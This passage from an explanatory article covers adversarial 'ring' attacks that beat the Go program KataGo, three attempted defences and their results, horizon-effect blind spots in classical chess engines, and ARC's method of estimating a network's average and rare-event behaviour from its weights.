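In games that it loses this way, KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. The same channels had changed in a similar way in a later version of the network that had trained on ring positions.

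David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered a possible explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. In his simplified account, the network may judge a group by following its stones in every direction and counting eyes or liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the count would go round and include the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones surrounding it have eight. The ring should lose a race to capture, but if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12, and the ring appears to win.

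Wu says that such a method would work on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games, so training would do little to push the network towards a better one. His explanation fits KataGo's misplaced confidence, but the activations don't confirm it, because they show where the network distinguishes a ring from a broken ring but not whether it counts anything twice. A stronger test would be to patch those channels with their values from the broken ring and see whether the evaluation becomes correct. Even that might not settle how KataGo plays, since Leela sometimes plays a wrong move after its earlier layers have found the right one.

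The weakness was already partly known. Wu writes that he had tested other Go networks a couple of years before and found that they also had a lot of trouble with rings. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Nobody seems to have expected that an opponent could produce such a position in almost every game.

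### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest network as of May 2023, even though KataGo was using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

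Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after much more training, along with two others. In one, they alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They tried this because KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local rule that fails on large groups.

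All three resisted the original adversary well, but new adversaries beat them with other kinds of ring. In these games, each defender used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Games lost to a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The transformer, using 512 visits, also lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, even though that adversary had never trained against a transformer. Convolution is therefore probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays copies of itself may see too few rings to learn to judge them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

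They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This adversary won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits. KataGo makes this mistake even though its builders gave the network an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks take more computation. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any one attack takes little computation, so training on enough different attacks might eventually work. However, the differences between the rings are minor to people. Someone who understands why one ring is in danger can usually defend the others, while the networks seem to need new examples for each variation.

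### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve on its own rating scale. The project released stronger networks in March and April 2026 and transformer networks in the summer. *Transformers are here*, from AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games, reports that the transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a test against an opponent trained to find mistakes. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was no safer from such opponents.

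In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and that some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months. The newspaper describes calm territorial play in the deciding game and doesn't mention a ring. Shin said that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind, which may be a disadvantage for a player who starts two stones down.

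Three games are too few to measure the gap between them, and Shin wasn't confident that he could win regularly with two stones. Still, the surprise shows that people could infer little about games against a well-prepared human from ratings based only on games between KataGo networks.

### Blind spots in hand-written programs

Classical chess programs had blind spots too, and some follow from how search works. Suppose a program looks four plies ahead and is about to lose a trapped bishop. It finds two pawn moves that the opponent has to answer by capturing the pawns. Those moves and replies use up all four plies, so the bishop is still on the board when the search stops, and the program calculates that it will lose only two pawns. It gives away the pawns and then loses the bishop anyway.

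Programmers call this the horizon effect. Searching further along forcing lines, as Deep Blue did, catches many such cases, but a long enough delay can still put the loss beyond the depth of the search. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go experiments by the research group FAR.AI, suggested that some of the later attacks resemble this effect because they delay KataGo's collapse until it is too many steps away for the network to detect.

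Other blind spots came from the evaluation, such as the low value that Deep Blue's builders gave to pawn shelter. People often found these blind spots by watching games or trying famous puzzles, and found some failures of Go networks the same way. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem that all modern programs got wrong. KataGo's developer responded by training the program on that problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors.

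The repairs were different, though. Programmers traced Stockfish's slowness in solving Plaskett's Puzzle to a rule about which moves to search less deeply. They could change that rule and say which moves the change would affect, even if they had to play thousands of games to learn whether it helped. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was the same kind of repair, and it worked completely. For the rings, developers could only add examples and wait for someone to find a ring the examples didn't cover.

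Wang and colleagues attacked only programs with neural networks, so their results don't show whether older programs such as Deep Blue would have been as vulnerable to an opponent trained specifically to beat them.

### Averages from the weights

More test games would have revealed KataGo's weakness only if some of them had contained dangerous rings. ARC, which released AlgZoo and funded the work on compact proofs, is instead trying to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without needing to run the network on examples or know what any neuron stands for.

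One step is easy to do by hand. Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where the two inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum inside the ReLU is then also normal. Its mean is 0, its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, and its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, and the average of what remains is

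5 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.99

We could also estimate this by drawing random inputs and averaging the outputs. With 100 samples, the typical error would be about 0.3. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 85,000 samples.

The 1.99 is precisely defined as the neuron's average activation over these inputs, but we can't tell from it what feature the neuron detects, if any.

The next layer is harder because the outputs of a ReLU are no longer normally distributed. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂), which also averages 1.99 and happens to be independent of the first. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first and applies a ReLU. If we treat the difference as normal, its standard deviation of 4.13 gives an average output of 1.65, but the correct average is 1.41.

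To reduce such errors, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tracks quantities called cumulants at each layer. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances, which describe how activations vary together. Higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but usually makes the estimate more accurate. Width also helps, because a sum of many activations tends to be closer to normal than a sum of two.

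ARC tested this on ReLU networks with 256 neurons in each layer and random weights. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The practical advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because some minor operations take up most of the running time in the current software.

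ARC hopes its method will matter most for rare events. The researchers changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding 3. They compared their method with taking 5,695 samples, which requires a similar amount of computation. If an event has a probability of 1 in 570,000, it will not appear in that many samples about 99 per cent of the time, and the estimate will be zero. If it appears once, the estimate will be 100 times too high. The typical error of ARC's method for events this rare was less than 30 per cent.

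The same calculation can guide training, because it shows how a small change to each weight would change the estimate. A network could then learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training examples. As a first test, the researchers trained a small network this way to imitate a larger random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Even a good estimate of an average wouldn't have protected KataGo. Dangerous rings are rare in ordinary games and contribute almost nothing to the average, but an adversary can produce them in nearly every game. The estimate would have to assign such positions a very large penalty, or cover the games an adversary would choose. It would also lack the guaranteed minimum accuracy that a compact proof provides.

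The larger obstacle is that KataGo is a trained network, and ARC's method has good guarantees only for random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for. The researchers think they may need a record of the training to identify that structure. They conjecture that, with such a record, calculation could always do at least as well as sampling. They call this conjecture bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about chess and the two networks' strategies, without playing a game. The current method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and none exists for ordinary text, which researchers can only collect as examples.
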